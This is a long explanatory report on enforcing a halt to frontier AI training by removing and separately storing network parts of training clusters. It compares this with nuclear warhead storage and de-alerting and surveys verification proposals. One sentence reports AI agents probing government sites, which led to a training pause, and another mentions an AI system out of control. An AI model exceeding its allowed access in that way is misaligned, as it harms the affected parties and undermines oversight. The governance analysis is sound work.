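# Storing AI Training Hardware in Separate Parts: Lessons from Nuclear De-alerting

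## What would it mean to store AI hardware in separate parts, and has anyone proposed it?

Component separation is a possible way to enforce a halt to training frontier AI models, the most capable models of their day. The parties to the halt would keep their training chips in their data centres but move other parts that training needs, such as network switches, to a sealed store elsewhere. A government or company that wanted to resume training would first have to retrieve and reinstall those parts, which would take time and give inspectors a chance to notice. The idea comes from nuclear arms control, where some states have kept warheads apart from the missiles and aircraft that would carry them.

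A data-centre hall might have 140 racks of 72 AI chips each, about 10,000 chips in all. Before the halt, fibre cables connect every rack to a bank of switches, so the whole hall can train a single model. When the halt begins, technicians remove the switches and the small modules at the ends of the fibres and pack them in crates. Inspectors record the serial numbers, watch the crates go into a store at another site and seal the door. The racks stay where they are, with power and cooling. Each rack can still work on its own, for instance by answering questions from users of an existing chatbot, but the racks can no longer train a model together.

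### Accelerators and the networks between them

The chips in the racks are accelerators, built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia designs most of those now in use, and Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Huawei also design them. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often count them in "H100 equivalents", after an Nvidia accelerator that performs about 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. A training cluster is a large number of accelerators networked so that they can train one model together.

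Two networks connect the accelerators. The scale-up network consists of very fast links inside a server or rack. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a current Nvidia rack, the NVL72, in which 72 accelerators exchange data through nine switches housed in their own trays. The scale-out network connects each rack to the rest of the data centre through separate network cards, optical cables and a further layer of switches. A transceiver at each end of an optical cable turns electrical signals into light and back again. The racks also have a front-end network, which connects them to the internet and to the storage that holds saved copies of the model. If the inspectors in the example take away only the scale-out network, the hall could go on serving users through the front-end network, but that network would also leave a slower path between the racks.

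Frontier training needs many accelerators because it involves so much arithmetic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long training would take on 16 H100s using 8-bit arithmetic at half their theoretical speed. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> operations would take 7.3 days, and a run of 10<sup>24</sup> would take two years. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, needed roughly 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At the same speed per chip, training it would take eight years on 16 H100s and less than five days on 10,000.

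The second figure holds only if the 10,000 accelerators keep up their speed, which requires the network. In the usual method, groups of accelerators each process a different batch of data and calculate how the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) should change. They must pool these corrections, called gradients, before the next step can begin, and an accelerator does no useful work while it waits for them. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model, the data centre's power draw jumped by tens of megawatts at a time because so many accelerators started and stopped together.

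*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that running a finished model takes dozens to low hundreds of closely linked accelerators, while large-scale training takes thousands. Only tokens (fragments of text) have to travel between the groups of accelerators running a model. Component separation depends on this difference, because it would remove the links that training uses heavily and leave those that daily service needs.

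The gap between training and inference traffic depends on current methods and could shrink. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes high-bandwidth links as essential to frontier training, but only with current training techniques. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, likewise treats this gap as an assumption that needs testing.

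Real sites are also far larger than the hall in the example. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, the largest AI data centre held the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and the size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. Storing the parts from one such site would require a warehouse.

### Breakout time and the nuclear comparison

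Breakout time is the time from the decision to break an agreement until the forbidden result exists. Scher and Abecassis's group uses the term for the interval between a group's first attempt to build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than humans) and its success. Under component separation, breakout time has two parts:

breakout time = reassembly time + length of the training run

Reassembly time runs from the decision to rebuild a separated cluster until the cluster can train again. What the other parties care about is how much of the breakout time is left once they know what is going on:

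warning time = breakout time − delay before others notice

Suppose, for illustration, that refitting the parts takes 30 days and the training run takes 90. If satellites or inspectors notice the lorries carrying the parts on day 5, the other side has 115 days to protest, impose sanctions or do something more drastic. If the cluster had stayed whole and its operator had passed off the run as ordinary chatbot traffic for 60 days, the other side would have 30 days left. Separation gains 85 days in this example, and 55 of them come from earlier notice. Most of the benefit would therefore be lost if the parts could leave the store unseen, even if they took a long time to refit.

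Whether a halt survives may depend on the length of this window. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between two rival countries, in which each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and training takes place only in audited clusters. The agreement holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance by the other. That time shrinks even if nobody cheats, because the stock of computing power keeps growing during the pause. In the paper's example, the weaker side would need 12 months to catch up with the frozen frontier at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months two years later. The paper doesn't model hardware stored in parts, but if its logic is right, a measure that adds weeks or months to breakout time is worth more late in a pause than at the beginning.

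De-alerting, the nuclear counterpart, is a reversible physical change to nuclear forces that makes them take longer to launch. Taking the warheads off missiles and storing them elsewhere is one of its more thorough forms. For AI hardware, the accelerators correspond to the missiles, since they are bulky and stay at a known site where inspectors can count them. The switches and transceivers correspond to the warheads because they are removed and stored separately.

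The comparison with nuclear weapons is inexact in several ways. The warhead is the scarce part of a nuclear weapon, and only states make it, whereas the scarce part of a training cluster is the accelerator. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory accelerators use, Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all the advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce those chips. Switches and transceivers are ordinary commercial goods with many uses outside AI. A state that has handed in its switches and transceivers can try to buy more, which no state can do with warheads.

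Storing the accelerators and leaving the switches in place would be closer to the nuclear model, but it would stop the accelerators' lawful work. Unlike nuclear missiles, which do nothing for anyone between crises, accelerators run services that people use every day. A halt that preserves those services is less disruptive for its members and may be easier to agree on. Leaving the accelerators in place is therefore a political concession, and it keeps the more dangerous half of the system in its owner's hands.

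The third difference is what happens after reassembly. A missile is usable once its warhead is back on, but the owner of a rebuilt cluster still has to complete a training run, during which others can act. In this respect, separate storage works better for AI hardware than for missiles. However, a successful run produces a file that the owner can copy and move elsewhere, and putting the switches back into storage afterwards would not remove it.

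### The nearest proposals

A brief search up to December 2026 found no published proposal to keep the parts of training clusters in separate, sealed storage, though one may exist. Several authors have come close to proposing this, and existing publications already describe most of what such a scheme would need in some form.

The closest existing idea is a short entry on emergency shutdown in Scher and Thiergart's catalogue of verification methods. A data centre could unplug its AI chips while the rest of the building keeps its power, and cameras or inspectors could confirm it. Scher and Thiergart add that AI chips cannot operate without racks, cooling and networking equipment, so an operator has many ways to show that the chips are idle, such as taking them out of the racks and stacking them on a table. This is physical separation, but its purpose is to prove that nobody is training today.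 The entry does not specify where the racks and cables should go or who should guard them, and it does not estimate how long the owner would need to put everything back.

The fullest legal text is the draft agreement by Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta of MIRI. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and supervise those between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Article II defines "AI hardware" as all computer hardware for training and running AIs, and expressly includes chips, networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. That definition would cover the switches and transceivers in the sealed store.

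Most of the draft's obligations, however, apply to chips. Within 120 days of entry into force, each party has to bring every cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents into a declared facility and submit a register. The register lists the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips and their "associated interconnects", and the parties update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would then know how the accelerators in a hall are connected, which is the baseline any separation scheme would need. But parties have to give 14 days' notice before a transfer of AI chips, and as worded, this rule would let a party bring a lorryload of network switches into a declared data centre without notice. A separation scheme would have to extend the rule to network parts.

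Two other provisions fit separate storage better. The draft counts accelerators in the same location as a cluster, whether or not a fast network connects them, and a cluster as small as a single NVL72 rack is one example it gives of what needs monitoring. The hall in the example would therefore stay under inspection after its switches were removed. The draft also treats broken, surplus and decommissioned chips as working chips until the coalition's technical body certifies their destruction, and it forbids salvaging or reselling their components without permission. An owner could not argue that accelerators without a network no longer count.

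Article VII comes closest to storage. If the technical body concludes that it cannot verify what some AI hardware is doing, the owner must power it off, and inspectors or approved devices must check continually that it stays off. The technical body may also restrict the bandwidth between chips so that the chips can run models but not train large ones. Both measures leave the parts in the building. Scher and colleagues expect the shutdown requirement to matter in practice because current chips' security features are too weak for remote monitoring. Until better ones exist, they write, owners will probably have to accept permanent on-site inspection or keep their chips switched off.

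Separation adds little to powering off while inspectors remain in the hall, because they would notice within minutes if the racks came back on. It adds more if the host government expels them. A hall that is only powered off still has its network in place and can start work again soon after the inspectors leave. Removing the network switches would delay the restart, provided they are stored beyond the government's reach. The draft suggests that verification teams should be able to reach any declared cluster within 12 hours from an international airport. Such a team could arrive before training began if reassembly took several days, but not if it took only a few hours.

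The MIRI group also considered a far more drastic option, destroying existing chips and closing the factories that make them. A state trying to break out might then need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, and the effort would be conspicuous. The group decided against this because it believes inspectors can track chips and verify their use, so the longer breakout time is not clearly worth losing everything AI chips do now. The draft does allow the coalition to cap annual chip production, so that no party can build up a stockpile and then withdraw. Component separation would fall between monitoring and destruction. It would preserve the accelerators and much of their use, but would lengthen breakout time by weeks or months at best.

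Three members of the same group had earlier drawn up a list of the tools that a halt might require. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, name 35 measures under six headings:

- locating chips, by tracking shipments, gathering chips in declared data centres and inspecting them;
- controlling chip manufacture, up to a verified shutdown of factories;
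- monitoring what chips are used for;
- monitoring AI developers, through audits, whistleblowers and espionage;
- preventing the spread of models and of the methods for making them;
- restricting research.

Barnett and colleagues give three examples of data-centre controls, which are kill-switches for chips, limits on interconnects, and the classification of workloads from outside measurements such as power draw. They rate these controls as highly ready, meaning that no technological hurdle stands in the way, and give a low rating to controls built into the chips themselves and controls in software. They don't list removing network switches by hand, but it would presumably belong with the data-centre controls, since it needs only technicians, crates and seals. They also ask that a halt preserve the benefits of AI and remain reversible once safety is assured. Separating the hardware is easier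 to reverse than destroying it, and it preserves the benefits as long as single racks are enough for the permitted work.

Their appendix on emergencies covers cases in which an AI system is already out of control or a criminal is using one for a large cyberattack. Its measures include tracing the system to its hardware, slowing its spread and, as a last resort, shutting down parts of the electricity grid. Separate storage is meant for a halt already in force and would be too slow for these emergencies.

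The broadest comparison of proposals so far, by Koopmanschap and Barten, also has no category for storing parts separately. It sorts the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements, including the two by Scher and his co-authors. Five of the eight would limit bandwidth or latency between chips, and four include kill-switches. One of the eight, the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), relies, despite its name, on inspections, licences in the chips' firmware and bandwidth limits. As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten would shut a facility down completely. They count it as an advantage that an operator can cut the power to every chip from a single point, but this has the drawback that the operator can also restore it from there.

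Their scheme divides enforcement into three tasks: preventing the use of declared chips to break the rules, keeping new chips under control, and finding undeclared chips. Separation helps only with the first. They judge the third to be the hardest. Epoch AI, working from public sources and looking only for large sites, has so far located the facilities that house only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A state with a hidden cluster could still use it to train AI after handing in the switches from its declared data halls.

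Other proposals rely on detection alone. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies on inspectors with physical access to hardware and staff, and compares an unapproved training run to getting a plane off a runway without the air-traffic controller noticing. Storing hardware in separate parts addresses the worry that an unapproved run could go ahead even after inspectors notice it.

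In the pauses of 2026, individual companies decided to stop certain work, but none has announced removing hardware. OpenAI, for example, suspended training of its most capable models, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Talks between the United States and China have led to a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, but the two countries have not announced a limit on training or arranged to store parts.

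## How have nuclear-armed states kept warheads apart from missiles and aircraft?

Most nuclear warheads are normally stored apart from missiles and aircraft, although separate storage is untried for AI hardware. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimate that nine states had about 9,745 warheads available for use in January 2026. About 4,012 of them were on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. The other 5,700 or so were in central storage and would have needed some preparation before use.

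How many warheads count as separate depends on the definition. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) counts the weapons stored at Russian bomber bases as deployed because crews could load them quickly, although the bombers normally carry none. Under New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range forces until February 2026, each bomber counted as one warhead and the weapons stored at its base did not count. An agreement on AI hardware would also need to define "separate", for example by specifying whether a switch qualifies if it is kept in a locked room down the corridor, from which a technician could carry it back to its racks in minutes.

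### The withdrawals of 1991 and 1992

Non-strategic, or tactical, nuclear weapons are shorter-range weapons that the treaties on long-range forces don't cover, such as bombs for fighter aircraft, torpedoes and warheads for short-range missiles. During the Cold War, both superpowers spread thousands of them among their ships, airfields and army units. *Lock them Up* (Podvig and Serrat, 2017), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), traces today's storage practice largely to a series of pledges known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

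In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons. It would also stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons on ships, submarines and naval aircraft in normal circumstances. In the same speech, he took the country's long-range bombers off daily alert.

Mikhail Gorbachev replied in October that the Soviet Union would eliminate its nuclear artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles. It would also remove tactical weapons from its surface ships and multi-purpose submarines, destroy some of them and put the rest in central storage. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, promised to eliminate a third of the sea-based tactical weapons and half of the air-launched ones. He offered to put the remaining air-launched weapons in central storage only if the United States did the same.

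The timing suggests that safety and control mattered at least as much as slowing an attack. The Soviet Union was breaking up, and many of its smaller weapons were in republics about to become independent. A few guarded stores were easier to protect than hundreds of scattered ones, and unilateral pledges spared both sides years of negotiation.

The pledges did not include inspections. The United States reportedly completed its reductions by 1994. Russia told a UN conference in 2015 that it had cut its tactical arsenal "fourfold" and moved what remained to central storage on its own territory. US officials have raised concerns, without specifying them, about whether Russia kept its promises, and Russia rejects those concerns. Podvig and Serrat conclude that outsiders can't establish which weapons Russia has eliminated or how many it has left. In a separate July 1991 declaration on sea-launched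 cruise missiles, each side promised to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones and to report the number every year, but neither had the right to check the other's figures.

### Russia's central stores

The 12th Main Directorate of Russia's defence ministry has custody of every warhead not mounted on a missile on combat duty. It receives weapons from the assembly plant, stores and services them, and delivers them to combat units. In practice, only long-range missiles on land and in submarines are on duty with warheads attached. Kristensen and Korda estimate that the directorate's stores hold about 1,794 non-strategic warheads, and US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that Russia had "up to 2,000".

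Podvig and Serrat counted 12 national-level storage sites and 34 smaller base-level sites. They believe the non-strategic warheads normally stay at the national-level sites, each of which supplies a group of base-level sites up to several hundred kilometres away. The national-level site Vologda-20, for example, serves two missile divisions, two air bases and a store in Kaliningrad, the Russian exclave on the Baltic. Kristensen and Korda are more cautious about the distances and note that some storage facilities are near operational bases.

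Russian planning provides for a "threatening period" before a war, when warheads would start to move. The directorate could send them to base-level stores to await orders. Podvig and Serrat think this is likely in a period of tension, because the move would also serve as a signal. In an acute crisis, the directorate could deliver the warheads straight to combat units. Mobile teams at all but two of the national-level sites can carry warheads by lorry, and perhaps by rail or air, and arm missiles or aircraft in the field. They could not keep the warheads there for long, because warheads need protection and maintenance. Russia reportedly rehearsed the transfer from national-level to base-level stores in February 2013.

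Podvig and Serrat do not estimate how long any of this would take. As an illustration, a convoy averaging 40 kilometres an hour would need ten hours to drive 400 kilometres, and crews would need more time to load the warheads and fit them on arrival. Keeping non-strategic warheads separate might therefore delay Russia by about a day if the roads and crews were ready.

The directorate's separate custody of the warheads makes it harder for a field commander to use one without orders, or for a thief to steal one from an airfield. But the directorate and the combat units answer to the same defence minister, so the directorate would not obstruct an order from the government. A store of network switches would have the same limitation if it were run by the government that owns the data centres.

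Russia's long-range bombers are much closer to their weapons. About 200 of these weapons are probably at the two main bomber bases, in stores that can be several kilometres from the runway. Gravity bombs need no assembly of this kind, but the warheads for cruise missiles are also kept apart from the missiles, so the directorate's crews would have to bring them to the air base and attach them before anyone could load the aircraft.

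Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia could arm its bombers within hours or days, but that adding warheads to missiles that already carry some would take much longer. Filling the submarines' missiles to capacity could take months, and changing the load on every land-based long-range missile could take several years. These delays come from the work at each submarine or silo, multiplied by the number of submarines or silos, and have little to do with how far the warheads have to travel. Refitting a data centre may be slow for the same reason if technicians have to install thousands of small modules by hand.

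Kristensen and colleagues have seen no sign that Russia normally attaches warheads to its non-strategic missiles and aircraft. In December 2024, however, President Putin told his defence chiefs that it was important to keep non-strategic forces "on constant alert". He did not make clear whether he meant the launchers or the warheads. If he meant the warheads, Russia would be abandoning a practice it has professed for more than 30 years.

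### What satellites show in Belarus

Belarus tests how much outsiders can learn about a weapons store they cannot enter. Its president, Alexander Lukashenko, said in December 2023 that Russia had finished shipping nuclear weapons to his country, and a year later he said there were "dozens". Putin has also said that Russia has deployed non-strategic nuclear weapons there, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*.

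The most likely site is a Cold War depot near the town of Asipovichy. Since 2023 it has gained four layers of fencing, a guarded entrance, air-defence positions and a railway line, and the authorities have put radiation indicators on nearby buildings. The Belarusian brigade that operates Russian-supplied Iskander missiles, which can carry nuclear or conventional warheads, is based about 11 kilometres away. The railway line and its loading platform were still unfinished in March 2026, more than two years after Lukashenko declared the shipments complete. Kristensen and colleagues find no conclusive public evidence that any warheads had arrived by then.

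Kristensen and colleagues expect Belarus's nuclear-capable Su-25 aircraft to fly to Russia to collect their weapons instead of keeping any at their probable base at Lida, 40 kilometres from the Lithuanian border. Satellite images can show that a store has been built and connected to a railway, but they can't show what is inside. Satellite images alone also wouldn't show what is in a warehouse full of sealed crates.

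### US bombs in Europe and US bombers at home

In European NATO countries, the United States keeps its nuclear bombs a few metres from the aircraft, in underground vaults inside the hardened shelters where the aircraft park. Each vault has room for four bombs. The total number of bombs was estimated at about 180 in 2017. *Nuclear Weapons in Europe after the INF Treaty* (Podvig, 2020) put it at about 150 in 2020, and Kristensen and Korda put it at 100 to 120 in January 2026, at six or seven bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and possibly the United Kingdom.

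American custody separates the bombs from the allies' aircraft. At one base each in Belgium, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, a US unit of about 110 people guards, maintains and accounts for the weapons. The host country supplies aircraft and pilots. In a war, the US unit would hand the bombs to the commander of the host country's strike wing only after the US president had authorised their use and NATO had approved it. Code locks inside the weapons, called permissive action links, add a further barrier.

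This arrangement delays a host country very little if the United States agrees to release the bombs, but it is a serious obstacle if the United States refuses. The Dutch air force would have to overpower an American unit before it could remove a bomb from its storage in the floor. In this respect, custody by another state can be a stronger barrier with a separation of a few metres than Russia's arrangement is with several hundred kilometres. But it does not restrain the United States, whose own aircraft can also carry the bombs.

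The US Air Force defends the vaults by arguing that weapons spread out beside their aircraft are safer, quicker to use and more likely to survive an attack. Podvig and Serrat doubt that central storage would be less safe, and they cite security incidents at bases in Belgium in 2010 and the Netherlands in 2014. A single store is easier to guard but also easier to destroy, and the same would be true of a store of AI parts.

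Incirlik in Turkey is the exception among these bases. In 2017 no US fighter wing was stationed there and Turkish pilots were reportedly no longer certified for nuclear missions, so US aircraft would have had to fly in before anyone could use the bombs. Podvig and Serrat consider this the closest existing match to the separation they propose.

During the Cold War, some American long-range bombers stood loaded and ready to take off within minutes. Since Bush's 1991 order, they have carried no nuclear weapons from day to day. Kristensen and Korda count 65 nuclear-capable bombers and about 805 weapons for them, with about 300 of the weapons at the bomber bases and the rest in central storage. Ground crews would have to load the bombers before they could return to alert, but the 300 weapons at the bases would not have to travel far.

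The United States went further with another bomber, the B-1B, and altered the aircraft themselves. Engineers welded a metal sleeve into the fittings that would hold cruise missiles, then removed the connectors that would carry the arming signal to a nuclear weapon. The work ended in March 2011, and under New START's procedure for such conversions, the aircraft no longer counted towards the treaty's limits. The B-1B could still drop conventional bombs. This conversion is the nearest nuclear precedent for taking the network out of a data hall and leaving the racks to do permitted work, although the engineers removed the parts permanently instead of storing them.

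### A plan to verify that warheads stay in storage

*Lock them Up*, by Podvig and Serrat, proposes making existing practice binding and verifiable. Russia and the United States would move all their non-strategic weapons in Europe to a few central stores, and inspectors would check that none remained at other bases. Because both sides would have zero deployed weapons, neither would have to reveal how many it owned. That would avoid a dispute that has blocked earlier attempts, which arose because Russia had roughly ten times as many non-strategic weapons as the United States kept in Europe.

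Inspectors would visit the sites that should be empty, namely Russia's base-level stores west of the Urals and the NATO air bases with suitable shelters. Each side would provide diagrams of these sites marking every bunker that could hold warheads for long periods. Inspectors would never enter the central stores, for which each side would supply only coordinates and perimeter outlines.

An initial round of inspections would confirm the lists, and random visits would follow. If inspectors found a container that might hold a warhead, the host would have to show with radiation detectors that it held none, as New START provided for suspicious objects on missiles. In exceptional cases, inspectors could ask to visit undeclared places.

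Checking that a site has no warheads is easier than counting the warheads at a site that does. An empty bunker contains few secrets, so inspectors could use equipment there that neither side would permit near a real weapon. For AI hardware, the equivalent would be to search the data halls for network parts that should not be there.

The plan has several gaps, most of which Podvig and Serrat acknowledge:

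- Either side could deploy weapons for an exercise after giving notice, or suspend the whole arrangement in a crisis.
- An aircraft could pick up a bomb near a central store and fly on to almost any airfield, although it could not stay there armed for long.
- Nuclear and conventional sea-launched cruise missiles are hard to tell apart, so inspectors would also need access to ships and submarines.
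- NATO has no central store in Europe. Its members would have to send the bombs back to New Mexico, which would be politically contentious, or prepare bunkers away from the runways at one or more European bases.

The right to suspend the arrangement in a crisis looks like the most serious of these, because separation matters most then. It is still compatible with the plan's purpose, which is to prevent quiet or accidental deployment in peacetime and to make any other deployment a deliberate act that the other side can notice, because suspending the arrangement would warn the other side.

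Podvig and Serrat suggested starting with political declarations and voluntary visits to disused stores, then negotiating a treaty once relations improved. Neither government has adopted the plan, and New START, whose inspection procedures it borrows, has since expired. UNIDIR, however, tested the idea of verifying that nuclear weapons are absent in a field experiment at Menzingen, Switzerland. Its report on the experiment, *Non-Deployment of Nuclear Weapons*, includes a chapter by Podvig (2023).

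### China's move away from separate storage

China went further than Russia or the United States. For decades it kept warheads, missiles and launchers apart in peacetime, including those for its long-range forces, and had set procedures for assembling them in a crisis. The practice fits its declared policy of never using nuclear weapons first. A state that intends only to retaliate can accept a delay if enough of its weapons survive the first attack.

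Kristensen and Korda estimate that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026 and may have deployed up to 34 of them, compared with 24 a year earlier. That would leave roughly 95% in central or regional storage. The evidence for the 34 is thin. The Pentagon believes that a few mobile missile battalions may carry warheads during exercises, and US officials have said privately that submarines on patrol may be armed. The Pentagon also reports that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos, but there is no public evidence that these have warheads. Kristensen and Korda call their own estimate considerably uncertain. Much of the evidence comes from the US military, and Kristensen and colleagues caution, when writing about Russia, that the US military tends to favour worst-case figures.

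China's early-warning satellites are a clearer reason to expect further change. According to the Pentagon, they can detect a missile within 90 seconds of its launch and get a warning to a command centre within three or four minutes. A warning that fast is most useful to a state that can fire back before the incoming missiles land, which a state can't do if its warheads are in regional depots. If China wants the option of launching on warning, it will have to keep at least some warheads on their missiles. It reaffirmed its no-first-use policy in November 2025, but that policy doesn't require it to store warheads separately.

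India long kept its warheads apart from their launchers, but it may be moving away from this practice. It has begun to put missiles in sealed canisters and to send submarines on patrol, and Kristensen and Korda think it may now occasionally deploy about 12 warheads on one submarine. Pakistan still stores its warheads separately, and Israel probably does too. The United States is developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its navy, and Kristensen and Korda describe this as a direct violation of a pledge it made in 1992.

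None of these governments needed another state's consent to end separate storage. They had adopted it for their own reasons and kept custody of the warheads, and for the most part nobody else had a right to inspect the arrangement. By contrast, NATO countries that would deliver American bombs need American custodians to hand them over, and Belarus would probably need Russian custodians to do the same. If a halt to AI training is meant to bind a government that later changes its mind, national storage on the Russian or Chinese model will not be enough.

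## How much time was nuclear de-alerting meant to buy, and why did critics object?

Long-range missiles are the main exception to separate storage in the United States and Russia. Many of them carry their warheads all the time, and crews can launch them within minutes of an order. In the 1990s, several American analysts proposed lengthening that time by a few hours to several months. Critics in both countries replied that some of the measures would make nuclear war more likely.

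*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997), the best-known de-alerting proposal, opens with a false alarm. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket climbing from the sea off Norway. It was an American scientific probe studying the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the right people. For the first time, President Yeltsin's aides activated the case from which he could order a nuclear launch. Officers took about eight minutes to establish that the rocket was heading out to sea, only a few minutes before the deadline for a response.

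Leaders faced a deadline because both countries were prepared to launch on warning, before incoming warheads could destroy their missiles. A missile from a submarine in the North Atlantic could reach Moscow in about 15 minutes, so Russia had a few minutes to detect an attack, a few to decide and a few to pass on the order. A 24-hour delay would be almost a hundred times as long as those 15 minutes, and leaders would have to wait and see whether the alarm was real.

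Even a few hours would be enough for that purpose. A halt to AI training needs a much longer delay, because it has to work even against a government that has decided to break the agreement.

### A ladder of delays

Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to act first and Russia to follow, without waiting for a treaty. They expected most of the work to take a year or two. President Bush had set a precedent in 1991, when he took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert within days. Crews pinned open the safety switches in the silos so nobody could ignite the engines remotely.

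Blair's *De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter in *Reykjavik Revisited* (2008), later set out a longer programme. It would start by changing war plans and switches, then store warheads near their missiles within one to three years and move them to depots on land within four to six. Karas's *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2001), a sceptical study from Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, gives an estimate for one step that the advocates did not quantify. The inspections in the table are those that START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, allowed each side to make at the other's bases.

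| Measure | Time to reverse | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Remove target data and drop plans for prompt launch | Many hours to reload the targets; many days to restore the old procedures | Poorly |
| Disable the launchers of truck-mounted missiles | At least a few hours | Random inspections |
| Keep submarines at sea on reduced alert | 18 hours in existing US practice; at least 24 hours as proposed | Only with elaborate new arrangements |
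| Pin open the ignition switches of missiles in silos | About 24 hours | Random inspections, giving modest confidence |
| Fix the silo lids shut | No estimate, but crews would need heavy equipment | Random inspections |
| Disable a missile's power supply or guidance system | Hours or at most days, according to Karas | Inspections; later, electronic seals that report by satellite |
| Store warheads in empty silos or launch tubes beside the missiles | Days to weeks | Joint monitoring of warheads and launchers |
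| Store warheads in depots | Weeks to months | Satellites, inspections of the missiles and an exact count of the warheads |

The delays come from ordinary manual work. To undo a pinned switch, a maintenance crew has to enter the silo, take out the pin and close the switch by hand. On a submarine, the 18 hours include the time needed to remove the flood plates from the launch tubes. American crews could also take out their missiles' guidance systems and store them on board, but Russian crews could not reach their missiles from inside the vessel. High-pressure gas opens the hinged lid of a Russian silo, and without the device that generates the gas, only a large crane could lift the lid.

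Russia considered fixing the lids or removing batteries because its experts said the country had too little storage space for the warheads. Another option was to replace the missiles' pointed nose cones with flat covers, which would protect the warheads but prevent the missiles from flying. The United States preferred removing the warheads because it was more confident in a measure that took weeks to undo.

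The delay grows with the number of missiles, as it does when adding warheads to Russia's missiles. Karas estimates that crews could put the warheads back on a single missile in hours or days, but would need weeks or months for tens or hundreds of missiles. Blair himself, whom Karas quotes, had once expected the American land-based force to need years because the air force had so few trained crews, warhead bays and installation tools. He considered this a defect that money could fix. A government can therefore shorten the delay after signing an agreement by buying equipment and training people, without touching the missiles.

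### Why deeper separation needs better inspection

Blair observes that deeper separation makes verification both easier and more critical. It is easier because an inspector can see that a missile has no warhead, and refitting hundreds of warheads is a large job. A pinned switch, by contrast, is hidden inside a silo, and a technician can release it quickly. Bailey and Barish (1998), in *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces*, a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, doubt that anyone could verify most of the measures. They accept that others could normally observe warheads going back onto missiles, but think a determined state might find a way to do it secretly.

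Moving warheads into depots makes verification more important, because a small amount of cheating could achieve much more. While each side has 1,000 warheads ready to launch, ten hidden ones make little difference. If both sides have moved all their warheads into, say, five depots each, ten hidden warheads could destroy the other side's entire stock. Blair would therefore accept depots only if inspectors accounted for every warhead, any state that wanted to re-alert had to follow a strict procedure, and the other nuclear powers took part, since even a small arsenal could threaten the depots. Limits on conventional forces might also be needed.

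Karas points out that inspectors could follow each warhead from its missile to the depot and still not know whether the owner had spares elsewhere. They would have to keep checking the missiles anyway, and he sees little or no advantage in monitoring the depot as well. His argument applies even more strongly to network switches, because the owner could buy more.

### The race to re-alert

Neither government adopted the full programme. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) reported that the two countries still had many hundreds of weapons ready to launch within minutes, and Kristensen and Korda's figures for 2026 show that weapons remain on high alert.

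Critics worried most that, in a crisis, two countries with disassembled forces would each fear that the other was about to put its weapons back together. Bailey and Barish expect a "regeneration race" to begin well before any crisis, with each side practising and streamlining the work in peacetime and perhaps neglecting safety to save time. Once a crisis came, neither side could tell whether the other would stop after restoring its weapons, and the first to finish could attack while its opponent's missiles were still unusable. A government that did not practise would avoid some of these dangers, but its crews might be unable to restore its weapons when it needed them.

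Three Russian experts, Viktor Koltunov, Eugene Miasnikov and Leonid Ryabikhin, made the same objection at a meeting described in the EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009). They considered it almost impossible to give both sides equal reassembly times and also verify the arrangement. They added that sabotage could slow one side down even if the times were equal on paper.

The advocates' main reply was that a country with enough weapons beyond an enemy's reach need not win a race to mobilise. Under the plan by Blair and colleagues, six American submarines carrying up to 576 warheads would remain undetectable at sea. Their crews would need about a day to prepare a launch, but could do so after an attack. Walter Slocombe, a former Pentagon official who opposed many de-alerting measures, accepted part of this reasoning. He thought a race to mobilise was dangerous when the loser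 would end up at a decisive disadvantage, but much less so when both sides were confident that neither could gain from it.

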